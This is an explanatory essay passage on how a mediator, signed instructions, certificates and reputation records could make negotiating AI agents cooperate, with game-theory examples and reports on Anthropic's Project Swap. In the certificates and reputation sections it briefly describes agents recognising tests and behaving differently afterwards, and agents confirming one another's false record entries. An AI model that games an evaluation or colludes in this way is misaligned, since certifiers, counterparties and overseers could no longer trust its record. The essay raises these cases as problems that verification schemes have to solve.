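Fines and bonuses change what agents do once they meet. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that a mediator, such as a marketplace operator, should step in earlier, when deployers choose their agents. They treat this choice as a game in which each deployer's payoff depends on the models, tools and instructions that all the deployers select. The mediator can change this game in several ways.

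One way a mediator can set incentives is to ban an option. In one example, two firms negotiate contracts through agents. Each firm chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one, and the second firm can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Without a ban, both firms choose the cheap model, the second firm uses the tool, and each earns 3.90. If the mediator bans the tool, the first firm earns 4.62 and the second earns 3.85. Total earnings rise from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second firm is slightly worse off and would have reason to get around the ban.

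The mediator can also promise payments. In a second example, two firms have to choose between free-form language and a structured format for their agents' messages. Both lose 2 if they choose differently. If both choose free-form language, the first firm earns 5 and the second 3. If both choose the structured format, the first earns 3 and the second 5. The mediator can promise 8 to whichever firm chooses free-form language while the other does not. Free-form language is then the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay.

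This free solution works because neither firm wants to leave the agreed format once both have adopted it. It would not work for two profit-seeking firms in the oak market if their agents' types were hidden. Firm A gains 2 by secretly replacing its fair agent with a selfish one while B keeps a fair one, so a sponsor would have to pay A at least 2 every season to prevent the switch.

A mediator can also recommend a choice to each firm. In the message-format example, it could toss a coin and tell both firms to use the format that came up. Each would earn 4 on average, and neither would gain by ignoring the recommendation. In the oak market, a selfish agent would ignore advice to cooperate, because defecting always earns it more. The advice could still help two fair agents that each believe the other is fair, because they only need to settle on one of two equilibria.

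All these measures depend on knowing which agent each firm deploys. A marketplace that hosts the agents can check their models and tools, and charge for them or block them. If firms run their own agents, a firm could register an approved model and use a different one, or use the approved model and tell it to over-order. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that bans can discourage useful tools and encourage evasion, and that many open systems have nobody with the authority to collect or enforce payments.

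### Signed instructions

A deployer could also show others what it has told its agent to do. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic is consulting law firms about "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. The company reportedly wants to understand how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome, and is considering how often an agent should ask its user for guidance.

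One idea is to give agents digitally signed documents that state the user's instructions and aims, and the rules the agent must follow. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* compares such a document to a power of attorney. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic studia le regole per gli agenti AI che negoziano per te*, agents could use the documents to check one another's mandates. This could help an agent judge its counterpart without becoming "paranoid", one of the difficulties Anthropic is said to be examining. These accounts rely on unnamed sources and describe ideas still under discussion, and Realtid notes that Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times.

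A signature would show that Firm B approved a set of instructions, but not that B's agent had no other instructions or would follow the ones it had. B could sign a promise to order moderately and then send its agent a private message that overrides it. To rule this out, somebody would have to check everything the agent receives while it is working, which is easier on a shared platform than on B's own computers.

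Firms can use even honest disclosure to gain an advantage in bargaining. As described earlier, an instruction to reject any offer below 40 percent is useless if the proposer can't see it. If a signed document proved that the agent had to follow it, the proposer would do best to offer 40 percent. The proposer's firm could respond by publishing its own binding instruction to keep at least 70 percent, and the two agents could then never reach a deal. A rule that required disclosure without limiting what firms may demand could therefore make some negotiations harder.

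Instructions may also reveal little about how an agent will perform. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. The researchers then re-ran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to Realtid, half of the 201 participants' agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from the cheapest model, Haiku, to the more powerful Opus made about six times as much difference.

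A mandate to disclose only an agent's instructions would therefore have left out the more important factor, the model. In Anthropic's earlier market for second-hand goods, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both sides used Opus. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study in which weaker seller agents lost up to 14 percent of their profit compared with negotiations between equally capable agents. It quotes a researcher who wants firms to be more open about their use of AI. If models were disclosed, a deployer would know when its own agent was outmatched, but not whether the other agent was fair.

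### Certificates

An independent body could test agents instead of relying on what their deployers disclose. Realtid reports that Project Swap's researchers compare AI agents to human representatives. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and brokers and financial advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

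Such a test would have been useful in the book market. After a five-minute conversation, the agents ranked 61 percent of pairs of books the same way their users did, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the participants, so even an agent that followed its mandate faithfully could pursue the wrong outcome.

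A test of loyalty to the client would not tell B whether A's agent was fair to others. For that, the certifier would have to measure social preferences, and its errors would matter a great deal. A fair agent with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6 cooperates in a single season only if it is at least 5/6 sure that its partner will. Suppose that half of all agents are fair, that every fair agent passes the test, and that a share s of selfish agents passes by mistake. A certified agent is then fair with probability

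0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5s) = 1 / (1 + s)

This is at least 5/6 only if s is 0.2 or less, so the test has to catch at least 80 percent of selfish agents. If only a fifth of agents are fair, the test has to catch at least 95 percent of the selfish ones.

Selfish agents have the most to gain from passing certification, since a certified selfish agent earns 5 from each fair partner and a certified fair agent earns 3. Deployers would therefore have reason to train their agents on whatever the certifier measures. An agent might also recognise the test and behave differently afterwards. A certificate would therefore have to specify the exact model and instructions it covers, expire when either changes, and depend partly on unannounced checks during ordinary work.

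### Reputation records

A record of past orders avoids some of these problems, because an agent has to keep behaving well to keep a good record. The record can also influence selfish agents, as repeated dealings with one partner can. If other firms refuse to cooperate with an agent that has defected, its deployer loses future profit whatever the agent's type.

The record has to be about the right firm, however. Suppose that an agent can defect, earn 5 instead of 3, and return next season under a new name with a clean record. The threat of a bad reputation then has no effect. The market could respond by defecting against every newcomer for its first two seasons, so that each change of name costs the firm 2 in both of them. A selfish agent with discount factor δ then keeps cooperating if

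2δ + 2δ² ≥ 2, that is, if δ is at least about 0.62

A single season of probation would not deter an agent that discounts the future, because it would gain 2 and lose only 2δ. Probation also hurts honest newcomers, who earn 1 instead of 3 until it ends. Linking each record to a legally registered company would make changing names more expensive without penalising every newcomer.

The entries must also be true, which is doubtful if the agents keep the record themselves and can confirm each other's false entries. Loads measured at the forest gate would be better evidence than the agents' reports. A firm could also cooperate on many small orders to build a good reputation, then defect on one large enough to justify losing it, so the record should show the size of each order as well as the number of moderate ones.

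Even an accurate record doesn't show why an agent cooperated, so B still couldn't tell whether A's agent would keep cooperating when the contract is about to end. And if A replaces the model behind its agent, the old record describes an agent that A no longer uses. Other firms would have to put A on probation again after every update, or accept that a firm can build a good reputation with one model and exploit it with another.
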